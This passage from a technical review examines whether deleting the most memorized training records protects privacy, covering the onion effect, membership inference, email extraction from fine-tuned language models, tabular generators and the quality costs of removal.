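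The researchers then deleted the 5,000 most exposed images, trained new classifiers on the other 45,000 and attacked the new classifiers. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the attack had identified 1.5% of members on the full dataset, and most of its successes came from the 5,000 exposed images. Against the original classifiers, it identified 0.1% of members among the other 45,000 images. Deletion should have achieved the same rate if it had no side effects, but the rate after retraining was 0.6%.

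Each classifier trains on half of the 45,000 images, so about 22,500 are members. The researchers expected the attack to identify about 22 of these members after the deletion, but it identified about 135. Deletion reduced the attack's success by a factor of 2.5 instead of the expected 15. The researchers found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where they had expected a fivefold reduction.

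### Explanations that the researchers ruled out

Noisy scores could produce the same result, because if chance had decided which images made the top 5,000, many equally exposed images would have stayed in the data. To check for this, Carlini and colleagues computed the scores twice, using two separate sets of 100,000 classifiers. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.9998 and shared 4,974 of their top 5,000 images, so noise does not explain the result.

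Deleting 5,000 random images left the attack's success almost unchanged, as did deleting the 5,000 least exposed ones. The smaller training set therefore probably doesn't explain why the remaining images become easier to attack.

Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, report a result that seems to conflict with this. They deleted part of an image classifier's training data, without aiming for the most vulnerable records, and retrained the classifier from scratch. They then ran ML-Leaks, an older membership inference attack, on the records that stayed. The attack correctly labelled 80.27% of the remaining CIFAR-10 images as members before the deletion and 90.87% after. On three other image datasets, the share rose by 7 to 11 percentage points.

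These percentages are true-positive rates without the matching false-positive rates. An attack that labels every record a member would score 100%, so the increase may only mean that the ML-Leaks attack labelled more records as members, whether or not they were. Carlini and colleagues held the false-positive rate fixed, which makes their random control the better evidence on the effect of a smaller dataset.

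One possible explanation is that a model has room to memorize only so many odd images, so deleting some frees room for others. To test this, the researchers replaced the 5,000 most exposed images with 5,000 randomly labeled images from CIFAR-100. A classifier can fit such images only by memorizing them, so if capacity were the cause, they should have used up the freed room and protected the other 45,000 images. The replacements had no significant effect on the attack. The protection therefore came from something about the particular images deleted, not from how much the classifier had to memorize.

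CIFAR-10 also contains many duplicates, which affect membership inference. The researchers removed 5,275 duplicated images, repeated the whole experiment, and still found the onion effect.

Deleting all 5,000 images at once relies on scores that go out of date as soon as the first images are gone. The researchers also tried deleting 100 images at a time, retraining and rescoring before each of the 50 rounds, and the final attack results were almost identical. Rescoring changed the selection only modestly, as more than 80% of the images in the single deletion were also deleted in the gradual one. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to avoid the onion effect by working in small steps, although a gradual deletion that went well beyond 10% of the data might end differently.

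### How a few records can hide another

Carlini and colleagues illustrate their preferred explanation with support vector machines, which are simple classifiers that draw a boundary between two classes. The boundary depends only on the training records closest to it, called support vectors.

In an invented example with one measurement per record, class A has records at 1, 2 and 3, and class B has records at 6, 9 and 10. The boundary lies halfway between the closest pair, at (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5. Someone who sees the boundary learns something about the records at 3 and 6 but nothing about the record at 2, because the boundary would be at 4.5 with or without it. Deleting the records at 3 and 6 and retraining moves the boundary to (2 + 9)/2 = 5.5. If the record at 2 were missing too, the boundary would be at 5, so someone who sees the boundary can now learn that the record is present.

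Something similar seems to happen in neural networks, although they have no support vectors. Suppose a training set contains several photographs of birds from an odd angle. A classifier trained on most of them will label another one confidently even if it wasn't trained on that one, so its confidence doesn't reveal whether that photograph was in the training set. If the similar photographs are removed, the classifier will be confident about that one only if it was trained on it.

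To find out how many images it takes to hide another, the researchers estimated how much easier each target image became to attack when each other image was absent. They measured the attack's advantage, which is twice its accuracy minus 1, so random guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. For each target, they then deleted the few images that hid it best and measured the advantage again.

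| Target images | Advantage before | Advantage after | Images deleted per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 images most affected by the original deletion | 0.42 | 0.64 | 25 |
| 10 random images | 0.34 | 0.42 | 25 |
| 10 images that were almost impossible to attack | 0.02 | 0.14 | 25 |

For the ten most affected images, deleting all 5,000 exposed images had raised the advantage to 0.80. Deleting 25 produced more than half of that increase. In one case, deleting ten images raised the attack's accuracy on a target from 66% to 81%. The effect is local, which also explains why the CIFAR-100 images, which did not resemble the images at risk, offered no protection.

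The researchers picked the first ten targets because their exposure had risen the most, so those figures show how strong the effect can be rather than its typical size. The random images better represent the typical record, and the attack's advantage on them rose by only 0.08. Most records that were safe stay fairly safe, but the advantage rose by as much as 0.20 for some images that had been almost impossible to attack.

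Because removing some records can expose others, the result of a privacy test applies only to the exact dataset used to train the model. A person whose record passes the test today may be exposed after other people ask a company to delete theirs, and the people most at risk have the most reason to ask. Carlini and colleagues also point out that an attacker could expose a particular person by choosing which records to have deleted.

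Two recent papers looked for the same side effect in defences that add noise during training, as differential privacy does. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes a proposal that keeps the most exposed records but gives them less weight and adds noise to every training step. Risk fell for those records and for the rest, with no visible sign that it had moved between the two groups, though the proposal's developers did not examine this closely.

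*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tested a filtering defence, combined with noisy training, on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST. The researchers used a blank image as the main target and trained 1,000 models, half of them with that image in the training data. Under the defence, even the most exposed ordinary digit leaked much less than the blank image had leaked without it. This is reassuring about the worst case, but it doesn't rule out an onion effect, because a digit could leak much less than the blank image and still leak more than it did before the filtering.

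### New email addresses after each deletion

*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* comes closest to a direct test in a generative model. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues again fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on encyclopedia text containing email addresses. They then prompted the model with 25,000 random ten-token snippets of web text and generated 256 tokens from each by greedy decoding. They counted an address from the training data as extracted if it appeared in any output.

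The researchers deleted the extracted addresses from the data, fine-tuned the original base model again on the rest and repeated the same 25,000 prompts. The new model output addresses that the first one had not. They deleted those too and repeated the process. After the fourth deletion, the prompts produced no more addresses.

So the layers ran out, at least under this test. But the test used greedy decoding, which is a weak way to extract addresses. In the paper's other tests, choosing each token at random from the 40 most probable yielded up to 800 times as many. The researchers acknowledge that other prompts or sampling methods could still extract more addresses from the final model.

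When Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the addresses, the retrained model also revealed new ones, unlike in the random control on CIFAR-10. Deleting addresses can therefore expose others even when the deleted ones weren't the most exposed, and the cause may have little to do with layers. Any change to the data might alter which addresses a model happens to memorize.

The researchers tried to rule out chance by training five more models on the unchanged data. Models trained after either kind of deletion revealed more unique addresses than these five did, where "unique" presumably means that the original model had not revealed them. But the five models seem to have used the same starting parameters and data order as the original, so they differed only through small numerical variations in GPU calculations. Deleting an address also shifts the text in later training blocks,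 because the researchers join all the passages and cut them into blocks of 128 tokens. A stricter control would be to train models on the full data in several different orders and count the new addresses each time. Without it, the experiment shows that deletion exposes new addresses, but not that the presence of the deleted addresses had kept them from being revealed.

The original model predicted the newly exposed addresses, like the old ones, better than addresses that were never extracted from any model, so they were probably already close to being extractable. This fits the layer explanation. It fits reshuffling equally well, because a small change is most likely to affect addresses near the threshold.

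Greedy decoding alone could also create a layer of newly exposed records. It gives one continuation per prompt, so if two addresses are almost equally probable after a prompt, only the more probable one appears. Deleting that address from the training data can let the other appear. Someone who sampled many continuations could have obtained the second address from the original model, so in that case the deletion would have exposed nothing new. The experiment does not distinguish this possibility from the others.

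Training on one person's details can also make the address of someone with the same first name easier to extract. In the same paper's experiments on assisted memorization, where an address becomes extractable only after the model trains on later text, deleting text with matching names prevented nearly all the cases. A simple classifier distinguished 192 such addresses from 886 others that had the same first names but did not become extractable, with a precision of 94% and a recall of 87%. Its most important feature by far was how many two-token phrases the address shared with the text the model had just trained on.

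This should make deletion safer, because removing one John's address takes away text that helps to reveal the other's. In an experiment that supports this, researchers trained ten models on growing shares of the addresses, from 10% to 100%, and checked whether the addresses already in the data became easier to extract as others were added. With random sampling, extraction rose in 41 of 45 comparisons, by about 7.5-fold in the most extreme case. Fewer addresses should therefore mean less extraction overall, but a deletion can lower the total number of addresses a model reveals and still expose a few people who were safe before.

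### Tabular and image generators

No published experiment on a diffusion model seems to check whether deleting the most-copied records makes the model copy others. In *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace*, Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) criticize earlier work on text-to-image models for this omission. Researchers had excluded memorized images, trained further and tested only the excluded images, so they could not have noticed if the model began copying others. Chavhan and colleagues cite the onion effect as a reason to expect such methods to fail, but they did not test this. They instead developed a method that edits the trained model.

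*Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* (2024) notes that Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator trained on data without duplicates, still copies training images. Removing the duplicates may have exposed images that were safe before. But the paper also points to simple images and overly specific captions as causes of copying, and these could have led the model to copy the same images even if the duplicates had stayed in the data.

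Neither Sule and colleagues, who deleted ten images, nor Fang and colleagues reported how often the model copied each remaining record before and after the deletion. On the Adult dataset, deleting 20% of the rows did no better than deleting 10%. Newly exposed rows could explain this, but so could noisy replica counts. Fang and colleagues could test these explanations by comparing each remaining row's replica count before and after the deletion, and doing the same for the random deletion as a control. They could do this with samples from the models they have already trained.

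For these models, the distance-ratio test can also produce an onion effect without any change in the output. Suppose a generated row lies at distances of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08 from its three nearest training rows. The ratio is 0.02/0.04 = 0.5, so the row does not count as a replica. If a deletion removes the second-nearest row and the model generates the same output again, the ratio falls to 0.02/0.08 = 0.25, and the row now counts as a replica of the nearest row. The change is only partly an artefact of the test, because the person in the nearest row no longer has a close lookalike in the table, so the generated row points more clearly to that person.

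### Predicted and actual memorization in Qwen

The language-model experiment by Borkar and colleagues allows an indirect test. The earlier formula predicts the memorization rate from the classifier's recall, and the predictions here are calculated from their published figures but are not in their paper. On The Stack, where recall in the top 10% was 86.0%, the formula predicts a fall to 3.72% × 0.14/0.9 = 0.58%, but the actual rate was 1.87%. On WildChat, where recall was 37.1%, it predicts 3.40%, and the actual rate was 2.90%.

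The deletion on The Stack was predicted to leave about 5,200 memorized sequences among the remaining 900,000, but it left about 16,800. If the onion effect explained the whole difference, the second model would have memorized about 11,600 sequences that the first one had not. WildChat, by contrast, had about 4,500 fewer memorized sequences than predicted.

The result for The Stack may not support that interpretation. Recall was measured on a separate sample, so the classifier may have done worse on the data used in the deletion experiment. The rates in that experiment may also include text that the base model had already memorized.

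Known text could account for the whole gap. Suppose it makes up 1.72 of the original 3.72 percentage points, which is the difference between the two samples. If the classifier found the text behind the other 2.0 points as well as it did in the separate sample, that text would make up 2.0% × 0.14/0.9 = 0.31% after the deletion. Known text would then have to make up the remaining 1.56 points of the 1.87%, which would happen if the deletion removed only about 18% of it.

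Such a low share is possible but hard to reconcile with OpenWebMath, where almost no memorization remained. Newly memorized sequences may therefore explain some of the gap on The Stack.

The other four datasets show little sign of an onion effect, since none of them had more memorization than predicted at this deletion size. A direct test would count the sequences that the model completes only after the deletion and compare that count with the same count after a random deletion.

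### When deleting copies protects the rest

Deletion probably worked better than predicted on WildChat because the dataset contains repeated passages, and deleting some copies can prevent a model from memorizing the rest.

Suppose a passage appears in 12 slightly different versions, and the model memorizes it only if it trains on at least eight of them. At first, the model can complete all 12. If the classifier catches five, its recall for this passage is 42%, and the formula predicts that seven memorized sequences will remain. But seven versions are too few for the model to learn the passage, so none remain memorized.

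Real models have no such sharp threshold, but the same mechanism can still make a deletion more effective than recall suggests.

Deleting copies of a record makes the remaining copy more exposed to membership inference. If a photograph appears twice in the training set, a classifier behaves much the same whether or not one particular copy is there, which makes either copy hard to detect. Carlini and colleagues looked at the five images whose exposure rose most when they removed duplicates from CIFAR-10. Deleting one or two duplicates raised the attack's advantage on these images by an average of 0.42.

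Deliberately adding a copy of a record would not defend it against membership inference. Someone would add the copy only if the record were already in the data, so the attacker would have to distinguish between no copies and two, which is easier than between none and one.

Removing near-duplicates helps keep a model from reciting passages in the remaining records, but it can make it easier for someone to find out whose records were in the data.

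### Better than random, but short of the prediction

The table puts the 10% deletions from the two studies side by side. The predictions for Qwen come from the classifier's recall.

| Experiment | Full data | Random removal | Targeted removal, predicted | Targeted removal, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifiers, members identified | 1.5% | about 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Qwen on The Stack, memorization rate | 3.72% | 3.65% | 0.58% | 1.87% |
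| Qwen on WildChat, memorization rate | 4.87% | 4.54% | 3.40% | 2.90% |

Targeted removal clearly beat random removal in all three cases, but on CIFAR-10 and The Stack it delivered only about 60% of the predicted reduction. Beating random removal shows that the ranking found records that matter, but it is a poor guide to how exposed the remaining records will be afterwards. A developer can learn that only by retesting those records on the retrained model.

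## What removal costs in the quality of generated data

Targeted removal can reduce copying more than random removal and still not be worthwhile if the retrained model generates worse data. A fair test would compare the quality of data generated by models trained on the full data, after targeted removal, and after random removal. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Borkar and colleagues report quality after random removal, though both report it for the other two conditions.

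### How researchers score generated data

Fang and colleagues score generated tables in six ways, each on a scale where higher is better.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Shape score | How closely the values in each single column match the real ones |
| Trend score | How closely the relationships between pairs of columns match the real ones |
| α-precision (realism) | Whether generated rows fall where real rows are common |
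| β-recall (variety) | How much of the range of real rows the generated rows cover |
| C2ST (real versus synthetic) | How hard it is for a classifier to tell real rows from generated ones |
| Machine learning efficiency (later task) | How well a classifier trained on generated rows works on real ones |

Fang and colleagues write that lower classifier accuracy is better, but they mark higher C2ST scores as better in their tables. The two are consistent if the score is rescaled to reach 100 when the classifier can't tell real rows from generated ones. The score must be rescaled, because TVAE scores 21 on Shoppers, and a classifier with 21% accuracy would do far worse than guessing.

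For language models, the usual measure is perplexity on text the model did not train on. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between six equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

For images, it is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). Researchers pass real and generated images through an image-recognition network, which turns each image into a list of numbers called features. They then compare the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the features for the real images ($r$) and the generated ones ($g$):

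$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better too. But a program that returned random training images would have an FID close to zero when compared with the training set, so a low FID doesn't rule out copying, and a model that stops copying could get a higher one.

### DynamicCut's costs with TabDDPM

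These are the scores for TabDDPM before and after DynamicCut deleted 10% of the rows.

| Score | Adult | Default | Shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later task | 91.09 → 90.81 | 76.79 → 76.42 | 92.17 → 91.08 |
| Single columns | 98.84 → 95.68 | 97.58 → 93.40 | 97.08 → 93.56 |
| Column pairs | 97.78 → 93.62 | 94.46 → 89.65 | 92.92 → 89.40 |
| Realism | 93.58 → 97.45 | 98.15 → 93.26 | 93.16 → 91.88 |
| Variety | 51.52 → 45.54 | 44.41 → 42.64 | 52.57 → 52.74 |
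| Real versus synthetic | 94.63 → 86.84 | 91.85 → 86.09 | 86.74 → 80.12 |

Fang and colleagues describe the impact on diversity and later-task performance as negligible. That is fair for the later task, where the score fell by about one point at most, but not for diversity on Adult, where the variety score lost 12% of its value. The real-versus-synthetic score also fell by 6 to 8 points on every table, so the generated rows became easier to recognise as fake. On Default, the memorization ratio fell by only about 0.6 points, which looks too small to justify the loss in quality.

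Performance on the later task can stay high even when the generated table gets much worse, because the task depends on only one aspect of the table. A classifier that predicts income on Adult may need only a few strong patterns, such as the link between education and income, and these can remain when the rest of the table gets worse.

Deleting rows can directly distort the distribution of values in a column. If a researcher removes a tenth of the rows, the full table is 90% kept rows and 10% removed ones, so a category's share can differ between the full and kept tables by at most 10 percentage points. It differs by that much only if all the removed rows and none of the kept ones belong to the category, or the reverse. In a table as large as Adult, removing a random tenth would barely change these shares, but removing the most-memorized tenth could change some by several points.

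But the results for DynamicCutMix suggest that this isn't the main cause on Adult. That method also deletes 10% of the rows by early scores, and its single-column score was 98.27, only slightly below the full model's 98.84. Unstable training is a more likely explanation. The spread of the single-column score across runs was 0.03 for the full model and 2.55 after DynamicCut, so some of the retrained models probably matched the columns well and others did much worse.

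On Default and Shoppers, the loss remains when deletion is combined with mixing. The single-column score on Shoppers was 97.18 with TabCutMix alone and 92.32 with DynamicCutMix, which deletes 10% of the rows by default. Deleting 20% gave 95.30, a smaller loss, which suggests that the deletion itself is not the cause.

CTGAN and TVAE lost little quality. Their single-column scores changed by less than 1.4 points on all three tables, and their later-task scores fell by at most 0.4 points. TVAE's later-task score on Default rose from 72.24 to 76.87. Both models match the data much less closely than TabDDPM even before deletion, so they have less accuracy to lose.

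None of these figures apply to removal by final replica count, the method that lowered the memorization ratio on Adult by 38%. Fang and colleagues report no quality scores for either the targeted or the random arm of that experiment, so it is unknown how the tabular method with the best evidence of reducing copying affects the quality of the generated data.

### Why variety falls when copying falls

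Part of the fall in variety may come from how the score works. In a widely used implementation, a real row counts as covered if the nearest generated row is closer to it than any other real row is. An ideal generator would score about 50, since a real row's nearest neighbor would be equally likely to be generated or real. TabDDPM's scores of 44 to 53 are consistent with this explanation.

Under this rule, copying a row always covers it. Suppose a replica lies at distance $d$ from the row it copies. By the distance-ratio test, every other training row is more than $3d$ from the replica, so by the triangle inequality it is more than $2d$ from the copied row. The replica is therefore closer to the copied row than any other real row is, as long as both tests measure distance in the same way.

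Fang and colleagues report results for eleven versions of TabDDPM on Shoppers: the full model, DynamicCut, and nine settings of DynamicCutMix. Across these versions, the correlation between the memorization ratio and the variety score is 0.91. A method that only stopped the model from copying training rows would lower the variety score even if the model still generated the full range of realistic rows.

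The same pattern could also arise because a badly trained model copies less. The DynamicCutMix setting with the least copying on Shoppers also had the worst single-column score of the eleven, with a spread of 5.00 between runs. Some of the reduction in copying may have come from runs that fitted the table poorly. Measuring variety against real rows that the model never trained on would help separate the explanations, because copying a training row gives no automatic advantage there.

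### Perplexity and benchmarks after fine-tuning

Removal does much less harm in the language-model experiment. Borkar and colleagues deleted the sequences that their classifier ranked highest, then measured the perplexity of Qwen-2.5 1.5B on 10,000 held-out sequences from each dataset.

| Dataset | Full data | Top 1% removed | Top 5% removed | Top 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack | 6.13 | 6.13 | 6.13 | 6.14 |
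| OpenWebMath | 10.89 | 10.90 | 10.91 | 10.92 |
| FineWeb | 18.39 | 18.39 | 18.41 | 18.45 |
| PG-19 | 18.83 | 18.86 | 18.87 | 18.90 |
| WildChat | 6.17 | 6.18 | 6.21 | 6.27 |

The largest increase in perplexity was 1.6%, on WildChat, and the other four were below 0.4%. Borkar and colleagues did not measure perplexity after random removal, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from having less data, but the increases are small enough that this hardly matters.

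The perplexity increase on WildChat probably overstates the damage. A random sample of chat logs contains the same repeated passages as the training data, and a model that has not learned them will predict them less well, which is close to what the deletion was meant to achieve. If the whole increase came from one held-out sequence in twenty, perplexity on those sequences would have risen by about 38% and the rest would not have changed.

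Deleting the top 10% changed accuracy by at most 1.7 points on five standard benchmarks of language understanding and common sense, run without worked examples. Accuracy rose in 13 of the 25 combinations of dataset and benchmark, fell in 10 and stayed the same in 2, with an average change of about −0.1 points. The standard errors range from 0.5 to 1.4 points, so these changes look like noise.

The benchmarks are a weak test of how much deletion harms the model, though. They mostly measure abilities that Qwen acquired in pretraining, which one pass over a million short sequences of code or chat is unlikely to change much. A more useful test of a model fine-tuned on code would measure whether it writes better code.

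### When deleting familiar code improves the model

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck*, did test this. They fine-tuned two language models with about 7 billion parameters, DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama, on OriGen, a set of 222,075 examples of Verilog, a chip-design language. They then gave the models programming problems and checked the answers with unit tests.

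Before fine-tuning, the researchers scored each example by how well the base model already predicted it. The score was the average loss on the 20% of the example's tokens to which the base model assigned the lowest probability. A low score means that the model predicts even the hardest parts of the example well, which the researchers treat as a sign of memorization. They then deleted the 10% to 40% of examples with the lowest scores and fine-tuned on the rest.

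Deleting 10% of the training records substantially improved DeepSeek-Coder's Pass@1, the share of problems the model solves with a single attempt. The best fraction to delete depended on the model and the measure. DeepSeek-Coder's Pass@1 was highest at 10%, but its Pass@5, which counts a problem as solved if any of five attempts works, was highest at 30%. CodeLlama's Pass@1 peaked near 20%.

Wang and colleagues argue that examples the base model already knows lead it to a poor solution that ordinary fine-tuning can't escape. They describe no random-removal control, so this claim isn't established. The benchmark used to compare fractions has only 156 problems, each worth 0.64 points, so some of the differences between the peaks may be due to chance. The result still makes sense if the model has little left to learn from familiar examples, but it doesn't show that deleting text the model would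 newly memorize during fine-tuning is harmless.

Finding the best fraction to remove also takes several fine-tuning runs. Wang and colleagues consider this impractical and propose keeping all the data and adding a penalty during training. With DeepSeek-Coder, the penalty raised Pass@1 on human-written problems from 42.63% to 51.99%.

Training can skip an example temporarily instead of removing it for good. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, trained Mistral-7B on artificial languages whose grammars they knew exactly. For one language, they ranked the training strings by perplexity and kept only the easiest, middle or hardest third. They compared this with skipping the strings with the lowest loss in each epoch and bringing them back if the model started to forget them.

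The temporary method gave a lower average loss on new strings than any of the three permanent cuts, and the model memorized less. But deleting two-thirds of the data is drastic, and the comparison did not include training on a random third of the data. When the researchers pretrained a model on ordinary text, skipping strings made the loss more even across test strings, but the average loss was slightly higher than with normal training in most datasets.

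### The long-tail argument

So far, the memorized records look fairly dispensable. Vitaly Feldman gave a theoretical reason to expect the opposite in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). His theory concerns classifiers and starts from the observation that many datasets have a long tail of rare kinds of record that together make up a significant share of the data.

Suppose that 10% of all cases belong to 1,000 rare types, each making up 0.01% of the total. A training set of 10,000 records will contain one record of each type on average. By chance, about 37% of the types will have no record, 37% will have exactly one and 26% will have two or more. If the classifier ignores any type that has only one record, it loses its only information about types that make up 3.7% of all future cases.

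The classifier can't avoid this loss by memorizing only the useful records. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, notes that mislabelled records and useful rare ones are statistically indistinguishable during training. The classifier therefore has to memorize both to benefit from the rare ones.

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory with a removal experiment in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They used a leave-out score like the one Van den Burg and Williams use for generative models, but based on the chance of labelling an image correctly instead of the image's log-probability. A score of 0.3 means that including the image in training raises that chance by 30 percentage points. For ImageNet, they estimated the scores with 2,000 models, each trained on a random 70% of the images.

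About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Deleting them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while deleting a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6 points. The drop from targeted removal was roughly 30% larger, even though the memorized images included outliers and mislabelled images as well as useful rare cases.

To find the mechanism, Feldman and Zhang also searched for pairs in which one memorized training image raised the model's chance of labelling a test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set. Most of those test images (1,298) depended this strongly on only one training image, and the two images usually looked alike. Deleting such a training image would mainly reduce accuracy on a few similar test images.

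*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) later tested the idea on language tasks, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts the results as further support. According to the survey, however, it is unclear how well the theoretical settings represent typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples can also help a model combine features.

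### How far the argument carries to generative models

Ghosh and colleagues extend the claim to language models. They count a string as memorized once the model predicts it better than it ever could by learning only from the others. When the model's loss on new strings was lowest, it had memorized nearly all the training strings from a less predictable language and a sizable share from a more predictable one. They conclude that some memorization is unavoidable when a model learns a language as well as it can.

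The memorization itself may not help, because a model could memorize strings as a side effect of the training that teaches it the grammar. The method that skips easy strings reduced memorization without raising the average loss on the artificial languages, so at least some of the memorization there was unnecessary.

The word-for-word completion test also selects very different records from those in Feldman's theory, which is about records that appear once. The sequences that language models complete are often repeated boilerplate. Ghosh and colleagues took 10,000 strings that Pythia-1B had memorized and gave them to OLMo-1B, a model trained on another dataset. OLMo matched or beat Pythia's accuracy on 38.52% of them. Some were predictable patterns, such as a list of consecutive dates. Others, such as Bible verses and software licences, may have been in both training sets. In either case,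 deleting one copy does little harm, which fits the tiny changes in perplexity that Borkar and colleagues measured.

In tabular data, the distance-ratio test flags copies of isolated rows more easily, because a close lookalike in the training table can keep a copy from counting as a replica. Long-tail rows may therefore be over-represented among those with high replica counts, although a model also generates fewer samples in sparse regions. The long-tail argument is a stronger warning for tabular and image models, which researchers test this way, than for language models.

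### Who bears the cost

An average score can stay high even when a small group loses a large share of its records. In a hypothetical table, 1% of the rows belong to people with a rare disease, and deleting 10% of the table removes 30% of those rows because they are unusual. The group's share of the table falls from 1% to 0.78%, which hardly affects the single-column score. If the data is later used to predict something other than the disease, accuracy might not change noticeably either.

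This could happen with Wilt, a table of measurements from satellite images of trees, in which only 74 of 4,889 rows represent diseased trees. Fang and colleagues credit DynamicCutMix with preserving such minority cases because its variety and real-versus-synthetic scores fell less than those of SMOTE, a method that creates new rows by blending existing ones. But because diseased trees make up only 1.5% of the table, a model that stopped generating them could lose as little as 1.5 points of coverage, which is less than the 3.5-point drop in the variety score with DynamicCutMix.

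Ghosh and colleagues trained models with and without a particular string and compared their loss on test strings that varied in grammatical similarity to it. Leaving the string out raised the loss on the most similar test strings, but had little effect on dissimilar ones and sometimes lowered their loss. If the same holds for people's records, deleting the row of a patient with a rare condition mainly harms the model's output for other patients with that condition and barely changes its average quality.

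Before retraining, a developer can compare what share of each group is on the deletion list. A group that loses 30% of its rows in a 10% deletion is a warning sign. After retraining, they can score each group separately against held-out records. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Borkar and colleagues report quality by group.

For image generators, FID is especially poor at detecting this kind of loss. If a model reproduces everything except a group that makes up 1% of the real images, the mean of its features shifts by 1% of the distance between that group's mean and the mean of the rest. FID squares this shift, so the missing group adds only one ten-thousandth of the squared distance to the first term of the formula.

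## What removal cannot guarantee, and how it compares with other protections

Deleting a person's record and retraining guarantees only that the new model did not train on that record. It does not limit how much the new model reveals about the people whose records remain, and because of the onion effect some of them may become more exposed than before. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) raises the same problem for deletions that users request, even with perfect retraining.

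After a record is removed, the same information may survive in a near-duplicate, in a relative's row or in a base model's pretraining data. Chourasia and Shah (2022) also point out in *Forget Unlearning* that when people choose deletions after seeing a published model, the records in the database come to depend on one another, and retraining from scratch no longer ensures the privacy of a deleted record. Targeted removal creates a similar dependence because a model trained on all the records determines which ones are removed. A record that makes the top 10% pushes another out of it, so the other record's presence in the final data is a trace of the deleted one. This trace is faint in a table of 28,943 rows, but the final data still depends on the people who were taken out.

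### If the first model, the scores or the deletion list gets out

Targeted removal usually produces a first model, a score for every record and a list of deletions. Each of these can reveal more than the final model does.

The original model still contains whatever the deletion was meant to remove, and a developer who has already published it can't recall the copies. Someone who holds both the original and the updated model can also compare them, so deleting a record can make it more vulnerable than leaving it alone. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) describes an attack on classifiers in which the attacker gives the same record to both models and uses their outputs to infer whether the original was trained on it. The attacker needs no access to the parameters, and the attack also works when the developer deletes a group of records together, as in targeted removal. *Deletion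 Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) describes attacks that reconstruct parts of deleted records, including from language models.

An attacker could use the scores to find memorized records. On FineWeb, the top 1% of the ranking by Borkar and colleagues held nearly all the memorized sequences, so someone with the list could check 10,000 sequences instead of a million. On The Stack, 59% of the top 1% were memorized. The researchers have released their trained classifiers, which is much less sensitive than releasing the scores because a classifier can only score text that someone already has.

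The deletion list is the most direct leak, because it names people whose records were in the data. The obvious precaution is to destroy the first model, the scores and the list once the second model has passed its tests, but then nobody can check how the developer chose the records.

### Two distance measures that disagree

Two measures in the same results differ greatly on how much TabDDPM copies from Wilt, the table of satellite measurements. One of them, the distance-ratio test, flags 98.48% of the model's output as replicas, which, taken at face value, would mean the model does almost nothing but copy.

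That measure uses the distance to the closest record (DCR). For each generated row, it compares the distance to the nearest training row with the distance to the nearest held-out row, a real row that the model never trained on. The DCR score is the share of generated rows that lie closer to the training data. If the training and held-out sets are the same size, the score is 50% when the generated rows are no closer overall to one set than to the other. *ReMIA* (2026) describes a version that starts from the training records instead, in which a share significantly above 50% counts as leakage.

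A true copy of a training row should almost always be closer to the training data than to the held-out data. If a share $f$ of the output consists of copies and half of the rest is closer to the training data, the DCR score should be $f + (1-f)/2$. The table compares that prediction with the scores Fang and colleagues measured for TabDDPM.

| Table | Flagged as replicas | DCR score if all of those were copies | DCR score measured |
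|---|---|---|---|
| Wilt | 98.5% | 99% | 52.5% |
| Adult, full data | 31.0% | 66% | 51.6% |
| Adult, after DynamicCut | 26.8% | 63% | 50.4% |

The measured scores are far from the predictions. The two measures may use somewhat different distances, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Most of the rows that the distance-ratio test flags are probably no closer to the training data than to people the model never saw.

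On Adult, the DCR score is close to 50% before and after the deletion, and the change of about one point is within the spread between runs. So by this measure there was little copying to begin with, and DynamicCut had no clear effect on it. Fang and colleagues report no DCR scores for removal by replica count, the version that worked best.

### Why a test for copying needs held-out records

An ideal generator, one that produces new rows from the true distribution without copying anything, would still produce some rows that the distance-ratio test flags. The rate is easy to work out if the training rows near a generated row are spread evenly over $d$ dimensions. Suppose the second-nearest row is at distance $R$. The nearest row is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius $R$, and the test flags the generated row if the nearest row falls within $R/3$. So

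$$\Pr\left[r(x) < \tfrac{1}{3}\right] = \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^d$$

With five dimensions the chance rate is 0.4%, with two it is 11%, and with one it is 33%.

The Adult dataset may behave as if it had only one numerical column. Fang and colleagues' distance formula adds up squared differences over the numerical columns, with no stated rescaling. If they didn't rescale, the census weight, which runs into the hundreds of thousands, dominates the distance, and age and working hours barely count. In their example of a copied row, the weight is within 0.6% of the original while the age is 13 years off. Among rows with the same categories, an ideal generator's rows would then be flagged as copies about a third of the time, close to the 31% measured. This could be a coincidence, since real rows are not evenly spread and the categories matter too.

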